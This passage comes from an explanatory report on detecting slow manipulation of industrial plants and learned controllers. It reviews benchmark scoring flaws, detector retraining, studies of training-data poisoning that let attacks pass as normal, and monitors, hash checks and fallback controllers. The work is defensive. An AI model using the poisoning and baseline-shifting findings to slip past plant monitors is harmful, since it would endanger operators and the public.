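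Several variants of the point-adjust rule are meant to fix it. One gives credit only if the detector flags a minimum share of the attack, which would exclude the random detector. A second requires an alarm within a set time of the start, and another counts only the readings after the first correct alarm. A time limit makes the most sense for slow manipulation, provided the designer bases it on how long the attack takes to cause harm. Researchers have scrutinized these variants less than the original rule. *Did We Actually Fix It?* found that the fully independent critiques it reviewed had examined point-adjust or the datasets, while the people who tested the variants had usually proposed one themselves.

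A different problem with ordinary F1 is that it rewards long alarms. In Wolsing and colleagues' tests on SWaT, a check on how fast readings change caught 25 of the 36 attacks but had an F1 of 0.01, because its alarms lasted only moments. PASAD, a more complex detector, caught 16 attacks and had an F1 of 0.45, even though its long alarms covered almost 23 hours when no attack was under way. An operator would probably prefer the first detector, despite its lower score.

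The choice of score can therefore determine which detector ranks first. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports on experiments at RWTH Aachen University with methods for sorting continuous readings into categories, a step some detectors need. One method had the best accuracy, another the best recall, and a third the best results on scores that combined detection with timing.

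### Attacks absent from the training data

Some detectors learn from examples of attacks as well as normal operation. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) tested whether three published detectors of this kind could recognise attacks absent from their training data. The data came from a small gas-pipeline system with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve, and included 35 types of attack in seven categories. The researchers removed one category at a time from the training data.

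Recall often fell sharply when a category of attack was left out of training. A random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) caught 97.8 per cent of the network messages that maliciously changed the controller's settings when trained on all categories, but 2.2 per cent when that category was left out. A neural network's recall for malicious commands to the pump and valve fell from 90.3 to 6.3 per cent. One category was an exception, and two of the three detectors still caught nearly all of it without having trained on it.

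The detectors also had trouble within a category. Three attack types sent random false pressure readings. When the researchers removed each type in turn, the detectors still caught the two with absurd values, such as zero, but did much worse on the one whose values stayed mostly within the normal range. Slow manipulation would look more like this last type, at least at first.

Kus and colleagues' result applies directly only to detectors that learn from labelled attacks. An autoencoder trained on normal data cannot memorise attacks in training. However, researchers often choose its threshold using labelled attacks from the same dataset, so its published score may still be higher than it would be against new attacks in a real plant.

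### Simple checks that rival neural networks

If most benchmark attacks are abrupt, a simple detector may be enough to catch them. Wolsing and colleagues built four simple checks. The first learns the highest and lowest value of each signal, and the second learns how fast the signal normally changes. The other two, meant for signals with only a few possible values, learn how long the signal stays at one value and how often each value occurs. To allow for noise, each check doubles the range it learned in training and raises an alarm only outside that wider range.

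Together the checks caught 27 of SWaT's 36 attacks. Twelve published detectors, most of them neural networks, averaged 25, though the best two caught 32. The range check alone caught 23. Wolsing and colleagues then ran the checks on other datasets beside three complex detectors, with these results:

| Share of attacks detected | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simple checks together | 75% | 64% | 86% |
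| Seq2SeqNN, a neural-network forecaster | 72% | 57% | 4% |
| TABOR, which learns the plant's usual states | 67% | 29% | 70% |
| PASAD, which learns each sensor's repeating patterns | 44% | 14% | 4% |

TABOR's 70 per cent on HAI means little, because its alarms also covered about 75 hours without an attack. The comparison probably favours the simple checks somewhat, since their inventors had to adapt the other detectors to new datasets and may not have found the best settings. The inventors also left out seven of SWaT's 51 signals, which no longer matched their training patterns, although other researchers often do the same. The checks raised 23 false alarms on SWaT, or about six a day, which is fewer than the forecaster's 37 but still a lot for one small plant.

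Other simple methods do well too. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) reports an F1 of 0.879 on SWaT for principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method much older than deep learning, and attributes the score to the linear relations between many of the plant's signals. More elaborate models have not always helped. Help Net Security reports that a detector based on a large language model raised near-constant alerts on most parts of SWaT. Wolsing's 2026 dissertation, *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, lists complexity "with little justification" among five problems in the field.

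Simple checks are still not a good defence against slow manipulation. A gauge that drifts by 1 centimetre a day changes too slowly for a rate check to detect, and a range check misses it because the false reading stays at the setpoint. The checks succeed on the benchmarks because most of the attacks change readings suddenly. A neural network's similar score on the same attacks is no better evidence that it would catch a slow one.

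### The retraining dilemma

A fixed detector becomes outdated as the plant changes, sometimes within days. Few plants use AI-based detectors, according to Fung, Zeng and Bauer's *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, so most of the evidence on updating them also comes from benchmarks. Shi and colleagues set the thresholds of five detectors trained on SWaT's normal week so that each flagged 1 per cent of that week's readings. In the later recording, four of them flagged about 80 per cent of the normal readings. The fifth, GeCo, which automatically builds a model of the process from normal data, flagged 1.3 per cent. Shi and colleagues did not identify the physical cause of the other four detectors' false alarms.

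An operator could not use a detector that raises alarms 80 per cent of the time, so the obvious remedy is to update it. Shi and colleagues updated only the average μ and spread Σ of the neural networks' normal errors, which are used to calculate the Mahalanobis distance T², and left the networks themselves unchanged. Every hour they recalculated both values from a 12-hour window that had ended an hour earlier, and they paused the updates while alarms were unusually frequent.

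The effect was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reading from an attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. On WADI, updating the description of normal raised one network's AUC from 0.450 to 0.785. On SWaT, it lowered GeCo's from 0.887 to 0.518, which is close to guessing. GeCo's original description of normal had still been good, and the update made it worse.

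Across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, never updating gave an average AUC of 0.751 and always updating gave 0.759. Shi and colleagues then tried updating only when the old description no longer seemed to fit. Their test was the typical hourly value of

T² ÷ number of residuals,

which should be near 1 if nothing has changed. They kept the old description below 3 and updated above 10. No case fell in between, and the seven above 10 ranged from about 60 to 78 million. This selective policy raised the average AUC to 0.809. All eight detectors below 3 would have become worse with an update, while four of the seven above 10 improved.

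The policy required the whole recording, which a live detector doesn't have. It also transferred poorly to a collection of short chemical batches, where updating helped in only 5 of the 17 recordings the test selected. A more serious problem for detecting slow manipulation is that a long attack raises T² just as wear does, so the test can select a recording for updating because it contains an attack.

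During SWaT's ten-hour attack, one network updated its description of normal behavior every hour without pausing. The description absorbed part of the attack, and the network's AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.771. Pausing updates during alarms raised it to 0.802. Another network's AUC fell even with the pause. A manipulation slow enough to cause no extra alarms would never trigger the pause.

### What a little bad training data does

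An attacker who knows a detector retrains can try to use the retraining to make a later manipulation look normal. Bad data can also enter the training set by accident, for example if an engineer exports a month of records without noticing that they include an attack. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) cites several studies in which autoencoders easily learned to reconstruct anomalies in their training data and could then no longer detect them.

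Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much contaminated training data harmed 11 detectors. They used only the SWaT dataset, with 449,919 records of 44 signals. They trained each detector on supposedly normal records after adding randomly chosen attack records, adding the attack records closest to the normal average, or putting random noise into some of the normal records. The contamination amounted to 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the clean training data, and they repeated each experiment three times. They chose the threshold and measured the result on separate, uncontaminated data.

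The table gives each detector's F1 before contamination and the largest fall in any of the 12 contaminated conditions.

| Detector | What it does | F1 with clean training | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Rebuilds a sequence of 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares the density of nearby training records | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Compares angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 0.674 |
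| Ordinary autoencoder | Rebuilds a single reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | Draws a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Rebuilds a reading from a linear summary | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram method | Checks how common each signal's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
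| Cluster-based detector | Measures the distance to groups of records | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Counts the random splits needed to isolate a reading | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Measures the distance from a trimmed average | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The five detectors with the best clean scores had the largest losses. For four of them, 1 per cent of randomly chosen attack records cut F1 by at least half. The LSTM autoencoder fell to 0.440, local outlier factor to 0.398, nearest neighbours to 0.335 and the angle-based detector to 0.305. A detector that flagged every reading would have an F1 of about 0.22 on these data, so the last two had lost most of their value. The fifth, the ordinary autoencoder, declined more gradually, to 0.566 at 10 per cent.

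The nearest-neighbour method flags a reading that is far from everything in the training data. If the training data include even a few records of an attack, a similar attack later has close neighbours and is less likely to be flagged. PCA and the histogram method summarise all the records together, so attack records making up 1 per cent of the data hardly change the summary. However, the more stable methods missed more attacks when the training data were clean. PCA missed 31 per cent of attack readings and the isolation forest 42 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for local outlier factor.

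Adding noise to normal records did little harm to any detector. This does not show that the detectors can tolerate drift, because the noise averaged zero, whereas a drifting gauge is wrong in the same direction every day. Ozbek and colleagues say that their result does not cover biased or persistent errors. Some of their other choices make the results look better than a plant operator should expect. They set the threshold on clean data, but in a real archive with bad records, that data would probably be contaminated too. They also chose the settings of the two autoencoders partly for good performance under one type of contamination.

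### An earlier, more reassuring result

Six years earlier, Kravchik and Shabtai had found an autoencoder hard to corrupt. Their detector retrained regularly on new SWaT readings, excluding any that had set off an alarm. The simulated adversary knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain, and tried to make it accept each of the ten attacks with falsified sensors.

The adversary failed in all ten cases at the attacks' original size, but succeeded in four when the researchers made the attacks smaller. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of those four. In the remaining case, the reduced attack was already too small to trigger the detector, so the adversary had not needed to corrupt anything, and a lower threshold solved the problem.

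The two studies seem to conflict because they test different failures. In the newer study, by Ozbek and colleagues, real attack records entered the training data unchecked. In Kravchik and Shabtai's, each new batch first had to pass the existing detector, which blocked large falsifications. Their adversary also had to keep the detector working normally on clean data, while Ozbek and colleagues measured only how much detection was lost. The check on new data probably made much of the difference, but the studies also used different networks and different numbers of signals, so nobody can say how much.

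Their results agree less on small changes. A check by the existing detector excludes only what that detector can already flag, so each day's readings from the village's ageing gauge would pass easily. The few attacks that succeeded in the older study were all scaled-down attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai tested artificial signals, such as sine waves, and attacks recorded over four days of SWaT. Neither test shows whether weeks of tiny errors would eventually shift the detector's baseline.

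### Keeping a manipulation out of the baseline

One defence is to keep a frozen copy of the original detector and run it beside the updated one. The frozen copy can't learn a manipulation that began after its training. Its false alarms will increase as the plant ages, so it is better suited to weekly comparisons than to real-time alarms. Shi and colleagues provide limited evidence for keeping an old reference. On HAI, they added a small trainable module to a network and left the rest unchanged, which reduced its average squared error in predicting normal readings by 27 per cent. Judged against the original description of normal errors, with false alarms on 1 per cent of normal readings, the modified network detected 72 per cent of attack readings, up from 67 per cent. With a new description fitted to its own errors, it detected only 50 per cent. The experiment tested one network on one dataset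 and did not isolate the cause.

Updating the threshold is sometimes enough. For one of the SWaT networks that flagged about 80 per cent of normal readings, a threshold based on recent scores cut this to 3.3 per cent and still caught 71 per cent of attack readings. Updating the description of normal behaviour instead gave slightly more false alarms and caught only 40 per cent of attack readings. But a moving threshold can also adapt to a long attack, so that the detector misses it. Another network still flagged 10 per cent of normal readings after the same threshold change.

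Delaying updates gives people time to discover a problem before it enters the baseline. Slower manipulation needs a longer delay, and Shi and colleagues' one-hour delay was short even for a ten-hour attack. With a baseline of the previous 30 days, the gap caused by the village's ageing gauge levelled off at about 15 centimetres. If the 30-day window ends a month before the current reading, the gap reaches 30 centimetres after a month, long before the tank overflows, and eventually grows to about 45. A drift of 1 millimetre a day produces a gap of 4.5 centimetres instead of 1.5, which is close to the ordinary daily scatter and large enough for CUSUM to detect within a few weeks. Harmless seasonal changes also look larger against an older baseline, so the village would get more false alarms.

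An engineer can review the new data during the delay and check whether a change has an explanation, such as a new pump or a recalibrated gauge. Kravchik and Shabtai's detector screened new data automatically, rejecting anything that caused an alarm. None of these benchmark studies tested human review, so its value is a matter of judgement. It would probably work best when the engineer has a fresh measurement to compare with the readings.

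Ozbek and colleagues recommend protecting the integrity of training records, much as Shinohara and colleagues do for the logs behind a controller. The village could do this by locking away a copy of the readings taken just after calibration. Protecting records is not enough if the sensor was already wrong when it made them. Related sensors can expose such errors, as they did in Kravchik and Shabtai's experiment, unless the adversary controls them too.

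Before a new detector replaces the old one, the engineer can run both on a locked set of recordings that includes known attacks. Ozbek and colleagues measured performance losses in essentially this way, and a fall from 0.881 to 0.440 would be easy to notice. A manipulation aimed at one attack might leave the overall score unchanged, so the engineer should compare the results attack by attack. Even then, the test covers only attacks someone thought to include. To test for slow manipulation, the set would need recordings in which a gauge drifts over weeks, and the public testbed datasets have none.

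## Experiments that monitor the learned controller itself

A detector that monitors only the plant can't catch a fault in the controller until the fault has changed the water level or the electricity bill. Engineers can also monitor the controller directly by checking whether its inputs still resemble its training data, whether its performance is falling, and whether its parameters are the ones they approved. They can add a simple, verified controller that takes over near a safety limit, an arrangement called runtime assurance.

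Each method covers only some of the four causes of slow change.

| Method | Poisoned training data | False sensor readings | Altered parameters | Natural drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing inputs with the training data | No | Only if the readings look unusual | Only if the plant reaches unusual states | Yes, once it shows in the inputs |
| Testing for falling performance | Only against a record from before the poisoning | Only if other sensors measure the performance | If performance falls | If performance falls |
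| Checking parameters or test answers | Not if it came before approval | No | Yes | No |
| Simple controller near a safety limit | Yes, near the limit | Only with a separate, accurate sensor | Yes, near the limit | Yes, unless the sensor itself drifts |

Most of the evidence comes from vehicles and simulated tasks, with changes that last seconds or hours instead of months.

### Inputs unlike the training data

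A learned controller may behave badly in conditions that its training data did not cover. Out-of-distribution monitoring raises an alarm when the controller's inputs stop resembling that data. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes an early version for cars that uses a statistical method called conformal prediction.

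The designer sets aside some normal examples, called the calibration set, and a neural network gives each one a score for strangeness. When a new input arrives, the monitor calculates

p = number of calibration examples at least as strange as the new input ÷ number of calibration examples.

If 20 of 2,000 calibration examples are at least as strange as the new input, p is 0.01. For normal inputs, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a single low value means little. With one reading a minute, an alarm at every p below 0.01 would produce about 14 false alarms a day.

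The monitor therefore combines several values of p into a martingale, a quantity that behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game. It starts at 1, and each input multiplies it by

ε × p^(ε − 1), with ε between 0 and 1.

For normal inputs this factor averages exactly 1, so the capital does not tend to grow. With ε = 0.5, a p of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5 and a p of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Ten inputs in a row at 0.01 would raise it to almost 10 million, while ten at 0.5 would reduce it to 0.03. Cai and Koutsoukos average the result over all values of ε to avoid having to choose one. One version of their detector applies the calculation to a short window of recent inputs, and another applies CUSUM to the logarithm of the martingale.

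They tested both on a simulated car that had to brake for a stopped vehicle. One network used camera images to estimate the distance to the vehicle, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning applied the brakes. The training images contained only light rain, up to 20 on a scale of 100. In the tests, the rain grew heavier during each run, and it exceeded that level in 92 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

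The detectors caught all 92 cases and raised false alarms in at most two of the 108 normal runs, depending on the settings. On average, they responded 0.6 to 1 second after the rain passed 20. At 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers 25 to 28 metres in a second, about a quarter of the distance it had at the start.

The false-alarm result may rest on very little driving. A run that Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail lasted seven seconds. If the 108 normal runs were all about that long, they add up to about 13 minutes, and a detector with no false alarms in that time could still average one every four minutes or so. Cai and Koutsoukos's calculation also treats the inputs in each window as nearly interchangeable, which is reasonable only if readings arrive much faster than the system changes. A window of 20 camera images covers one second, which is far too short to show a drift that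 takes weeks.

Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, come closer to testing slow change. In their simulated particle accelerator, a learned policy sets the strength of 22 magnets. A neural network compresses each measurement of the beam into three numbers, and the monitor calculates their Mahalanobis distance from normal. As one magnet moved up to a metre out of place, the distance rose from its usual range of 2–4 to about 5 or 6, so the drift showed in the inputs even though the network had no information about the magnet's position. Saxena and Scheinker give no detection delay or false-alarm rate, and an operator would have to choose the threshold.

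This kind of monitor would probably not flag the village's ageing gauge until the tank overflowed, because no input is more familiar to the controller than a steady reading of 2 metres. Poisoned training data are even harder to detect this way, because the monitor learns what counts as familiar from the same data.

### Unfamiliar or unsafe

An unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos tested a self-driving controller on a simulated road with misleading painted lines. Their detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Lin, Dutta and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated cart that balances a pole, in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025). They varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, and in many of these conditions the controller kept the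 pole upright even though the cart moved very differently from how it had moved in the training data.

The monitor therefore predicts whether the system is about to break a safety rule. A neural network forecasts the system's next five steps, and the monitor finds the smallest margin to the safety limit in that forecast. For the tank, this margin would be the height of the rim minus the highest forecast level. The monitor raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than C, an allowance for forecasting errors.

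The monitor keeps adjusting C, because a forecaster makes larger errors in unfamiliar conditions. It chooses C so that a share δₜ of past errors exceeded it, and after each step it updates that share:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + a(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the target share, a is the step size, and eₜ is 1 if the latest forecast overestimated the margin by more than C and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and a to 0.005. Each such overestimate lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, and every other forecast raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance when one forecast in ten overestimates the margin by more than C, and the long-run share approaches that target however much conditions change.

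The share may approach its target slowly. The formula that Lin and colleagues cite guarantees that the share after T steps is within 181/T of the target. At one reading a minute, it takes 30 hours to guarantee a share within 10 percentage points of the target, and almost 13 days to guarantee one within a single point. The guarantee also covers only the average, so errors can cluster at the worst moments. In the tests, performance dropped suddenly where driving was hardest, such as at sharp corners.

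One test used a simulated car in a corridor, with five of its 21 distance-sensor beams missing. A monitor that used the forecasts unadjusted predicted 48 per cent of the safety violations, with almost no false alarms. Adding the adjustable allowance raised this to 56 per cent. Lin and colleagues then trained additional forecasters on cases that the original had predicted badly. With these, the monitor predicted 94 per cent of violations, but about a quarter of its alarms were false. On a race track with five other cars, the full method predicted 98 per cent of violations, and about 40 per cent of its alarms were false. The warnings came at most five steps ahead.

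The method assumes that the monitor knows the system's state without error, and a falsified or ageing gauge breaks that assumption. In the village, the forecast margin would stay at one metre until water ran over the rim. The extra training would also use false readings, so it carries the same risk as retraining any other detector.

Measuring disagreement between neural networks is another way to tell harmful novelty from harmless novelty. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trained several neural networks to predict the long-run results of each action in a simulated local power grid with 907 connection points. Their predictions differ most where there is little relevant training data, and the monitor uses the size of the difference as its score.

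This score was hardly better than standard measures of unfamiliarity at telling unusual days from normal ones. Its AUC was 0.986 with the largest group of networks, against 0.977 for the best standard measure. It was much better at ranking unusual days by how badly the controller performed. Its rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.61 with lost reward and 0.46 with violations of the grid's limits, while the standard measures had correlations between −0.22 and 0.11. The better ranking would help an operator who can investigate only a few alarms.

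Zhang lists ageing insulation and corroding conductors among the dangers to a learned grid controller, and notes that such changes are often hard to tell from noise. The experiments did not include these changes. Each test lasted one simulated day and changed the demand, weather, prices or sensor readings, but not the cables or transformers.

### Falling rewards

The reward that a reinforcement learning controller learned to increase also measures its performance, so a sequential test can check for a decline in that reward. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier use of this idea in traffic control and warns that noisy rewards can delay detection.

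Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to reduce that delay when a task repeats in episodes, as a daily cycle or a production batch does. Rewards within an episode are correlated, and some parts of an episode are much noisier than others. A plain average gives every moment equal weight, so the noisy parts can drown out a small decline that is obvious in the quiet ones. Their test uses a weighted sum,

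s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x,

where x lists the rewards, Σ contains their normal variances and correlations, and 1 is a column of ones. The alarm sounds when s falls below a threshold. Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test does better if the rewards follow a normal distribution and the fault lowers all of them equally.

Suppose the village scores its controller once each night and once each morning. The scores normally have a standard deviation of 1 unit at night and 10 units in the morning, when demand is erratic, and they vary independently. A fault lowers both scores by 1 unit. If the village accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants a 95 per cent chance of detection, a single test on the plain average needs about 273 days of data. The weighted test, which counts each night score 100 times as heavily as a morning score, needs 11 days.

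Ordinary formulas for setting the threshold assume independent readings, but readings within an episode are correlated. Greenberg and Mannor therefore draw whole episodes at random from a record of normal operation and string them together, which preserves those correlations. They run the test on many such strings and choose the threshold that would give a false alarm in 5 per cent of them.

The researchers tried this on a simulated pendulum and two simulated walking or running figures. The actual false-alarm rates were close to 5 per cent per 30 or 50 episodes. At one episode a day, 5 per cent per 30 episodes would mean a false alarm about every 20 months. When they raised the penalty for using the motors, the weighted tests detected the lower rewards in every run, usually within a few episodes. CUSUM and two other standard tests often failed to detect them. On the pendulum, a test of the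 average reward missed the change even when the penalty tripled.

Smaller declines required longer windows to detect. In one task, a window of five episodes was enough to catch a 30 per cent rise in the penalty quickly, but a 10 per cent rise required a window of 50. The basic weighted test failed with a longer pendulum because the most heavily weighted rewards rose slightly while others fell. Running a modified version alongside two standard tests gave at least reasonable results in every case.

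These changes were sudden and the controller was fixed, so the experiments do not measure how long the test takes to detect a gradual decline. The test also needs a trustworthy record of normal operation. Greenberg and Mannor used up to 10,000 episodes and found that 300 gave reasonable results in one task. If each episode is a daily cycle, collecting 300 takes about ten months.

The test cannot distinguish whether a falling reward comes from wear or from altered parameters. It may also miss a fault entirely if the reward depends on a falsified sensor. With the village's ageing gauge, the controller would receive the full reward for holding the measured level. Only the part of the reward that comes from another instrument, such as the electricity meter, could reveal the problem. The test can also miss poisoning if the controller was already poisoned when the engineers recorded its normal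 performance, because that record would already include the poisoning's effects. They would have to compare its performance with an older controller's record.

Even with accurate sensors, rewards can react late because a controller compensates for small faults. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, tried to detect such faults by measuring how closely observations, actions and results depend on one another:

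P = I(S, A; S′) ÷ [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

S is the controller's observation, A is its action, and S′ is the next observation. H measures how unpredictable each one is, and I measures how much S and A together reveal about S′. The monitor learns the normal values of P and three related measures, and raises an alarm when any of the four is more than three standard deviations from its normal value.

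In 168 trials on a simulated running robot, this monitor detected 89.3 per cent of disturbances, while a monitor of the reward detected 44.0 per cent. Its median delay was 42 observation windows, compared with 184 for the reward monitor. The test favoured the new method, which had four chances to raise an alarm while the reward monitor had one. Hafez and colleagues also work for the company that developed the method. Still, the result fits the drone experiment, in which damage showed up in the rotor speeds before it showed up in the flight path. A slowly drifting gauge would presumably change P very little, for the same reason that it can pass a watermark check.

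### Checking parameters and test answers

Engineers can also check directly whether somebody has altered the controller. The controller's computer calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any stored number changes, and a separate computer compares it with the hash of the approved version. Even a slight change to one weight alters the hash, so this method can detect a slow manipulation at the first check after it begins.

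The reports also need protection, because an intruder might try to forge or suppress them. Das, Agendia and colleagues (2026) tested a reporting system in *AMORT-V1* with five small physical computers running OpenPLC, an open-source PLC platform. Each report carries a serial number and an authentication code that takes little computation, and the system adds a digital signature to each batch of reports. A gap in the serial numbers reveals a missing report. Signing in batches reduced the receiving computer's work by a factor of 90 compared with signing every report, which makes frequent checks more practical. Signing less often reduces the work further but delays the discovery of missing reports.

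The system depends on a trustworthy program to measure the PLC's software. Das and colleagues exclude attacks on that program and state that the protocol does not guarantee that the reported software state is correct. Their experiment tested the reporting system without a learned controller or a plant.

A hash is less useful if a supplier runs the controller on its own computers and the operator cannot inspect the parameters. The operator can instead send a fixed set of test inputs and compare the answers with those of the approved version. Ordinary inputs may not be enough, because an altered network can answer most of them correctly. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) chooses inputs for which even a small change in the parameters visibly changes the answer. With fewer than ten such inputs, it detected more than 99 per cent of alterations to neural networks of the kind companies host in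 the cloud. For the tank, each test input might combine level, hour and recent demand, and be stored with the approved valve command.

A chip's power use can also reveal that the neural network running on it has been altered. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) measured a microcontroller's power use while it ran each of four small neural networks. A single measurement was too noisy to tell an original network from an altered one by eye, but a statistical comparison over five calculations detected every alteration, with no false alarms in 1,600 test cases. The operator has to record the normal pattern before installation, while the network is known to be sound. Temperature and other activity on the chip also affect power use, so a pattern recorded in a laboratory might fit less well after years in a pump house.

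There seems to be no published industrial trial that checks a learned controller's parameters or its responses to fixed inputs. This matters little for comparing parameter hashes, which is simple, but it matters more for test inputs and power measurements because their false-alarm rates in a working plant are unknown.

All these checks rely on the approved version being correct. If poisoned data shaped that version, its hash and test answers still match and its power use looks normal. The checks also pass when a gauge gives false readings or a pipe fouls, because the controller has not changed. For a log-based controller such as DeePC, the engineer also has to hash the stored log, and would still need a method such as Secure DeePC to find records that were false from the start.

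Controllers that keep learning are hard to check because every legitimate update changes the parameters. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed controllers should never stop learning if they continue to receive feedback on their performance. An operator who followed that advice would lose the fixed reference needed for a hash check. As a compromise, the operator could update the controller in batches and have an engineer test and approve each version before its hash becomes the new reference.

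### Handing over to a simpler controller

Designers often discourage unsafe actions by subtracting a penalty from the reward. According to the review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), such penalties give no firm guarantee of safety at each step. Runtime assurance gets its guarantee from a simpler controller. Before each action by the learned controller, a monitor checks whether the simpler controller could still keep the plant within its limits afterwards. If not, the monitor blocks the action and the simpler controller takes over.

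In the village tank, the simple controller could be a rule that shuts the inlet valve. If the largest possible surplus is 10 litres a second, the water rises 6 centimetres a minute. To leave two minutes to react and close the valve, the rule has to take over by the time the water reaches 2.88 metres. Engineers then need to verify the rule, the switch, the valve and the maximum inflow, but not understand the learned policy. The handover also works without knowing how the controller was manipulated, because the water has to pass 2.88 metres before it overflows, whether the policy was poisoned or a weight was slightly altered.

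A monitor can also hand over control when conditions become unfamiliar, even if no limit is near. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a "safety wrapper" that compares the system's behaviour with what it learned in training. When the networks in Zhang's grid controller disagree strongly, a conventional optimiser takes over and calculates the cheapest action that keeps voltages and currents within their limits for the next step.

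Zhang set the threshold using simulated days on which the learned controller performed badly. A threshold that missed 10 per cent of these cases triggered a handover of control in 75.8 per cent of the separate test episodes. It removed 94.0 per cent of the excess cost from violated limits in the critical cases and 90.7 per cent of the lost reward. A threshold that missed 20 per cent triggered a handover in 61.5 per cent of episodes and removed 88.0 per cent of that excess cost.

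The protection is substantial, but the conventional optimiser was in control for most of the testing. The test episodes concentrated on unusual conditions, so the learned controller would presumably run more of the time on ordinary days. If it did not, the operator might as well use the optimiser all the time. The optimiser also considers only one step at a time, so it gives weaker assurance than a proof that the grid can stay within its limits all day.

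False alarms do less harm when they trigger a smooth handover to a simpler controller than when they summon a technician or stop the plant. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore alerts. An automatic handover avoids both if the simpler controller can run the plant adequately, so the operator can set a more sensitive alarm threshold. The switch should not jolt the plant. In Saxena and Scheinker's design, the replacement controller starts from the magnet settings that the learned policy recommends and adjusts them gradually.

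An automatic handover can also hide a slow problem. If a fouled pipe or an altered weight triggers the simple controller a little more often each week, the plant stays safe and nobody investigates. The engineer could count the handovers and monitor that series with CUSUM too.

The simple controller still needs an accurate measurement. Zhang's optimiser plans from the grid's reported state, so false voltages could lead it to choose the wrong action. In the village, a rule that reads the ageing gauge would never take over, but a separate float switch at 2.8 metres would trip on day 80, which is 20 days before the tank overflowed.

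## Monitoring in operating plants

Few learned controllers run real plants. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) attributes this to a lack of certification and proposes a way to certify such controllers. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies in that field are done only in simulation. Where a learned controller does run a plant, engineers have added fixed limits, ordinary alarms and a way to switch back to conventional control.

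| Site | Task | Length of operation | Limits and fallback | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, Yokkaichi, Japan | Two valves on a distillation column | More than four years | Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks; operators can switch it off | Vendor and plant owner |
| Fadhili gas plant, Saudi Arabia | Removal of acid gases | Announced in October 2025 | The plant's existing safety functions | Vendor and plant owner |
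| Google data centres | Cooling | Some months by August 2018 | Two sets of limits, automatic fallback, human override | The company itself |
| Two commercial buildings | Targets for the cooling plant | About three months each | Acts only through the existing controller | A survey of the trials |
| Research factory, Darmstadt, Germany | Heating network | Research trial | Return to fixed rules outside temperature limits | University researchers |

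The published accounts of these sites describe the guards in some detail but give no detection delay or false-alarm interval for a slow change. Nuclear plant operators have been checking for slow drift for longer, but in instruments rather than learned controllers.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control had not achieved this, partly because rain and snow disturbed the column.

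Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, trained a reinforcement learning controller on a simulator of a chemical plant (Yokogawa 2022). Engineers then compared its choices with live data and past operating records, including those from periods when something had gone wrong. For six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article in the trade publication Control Global about a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant's owner. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran a column at the plant by itself. Operators never took over manually, and all of the product met its specification.

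The owner, now called ENEOS Materials, officially adopted the controller after almost a year of field testing (Yokogawa, 2023). According to Sakura, it has since run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. In its first year, it handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

These claims come from the vendor and its customer. Yokogawa sponsored the trade-press coverage, and the Japanese government subsidised the original trial. Even if the claims are accurate, a record without failures limits the failure rate only loosely. If failures occur randomly at a constant rate, 35 days without one is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with an average of one failure about every 12 days. Four years without one raises that interval to about 16 months. This is respectable for a production controller,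 but the record covers only failures that somebody noticed.

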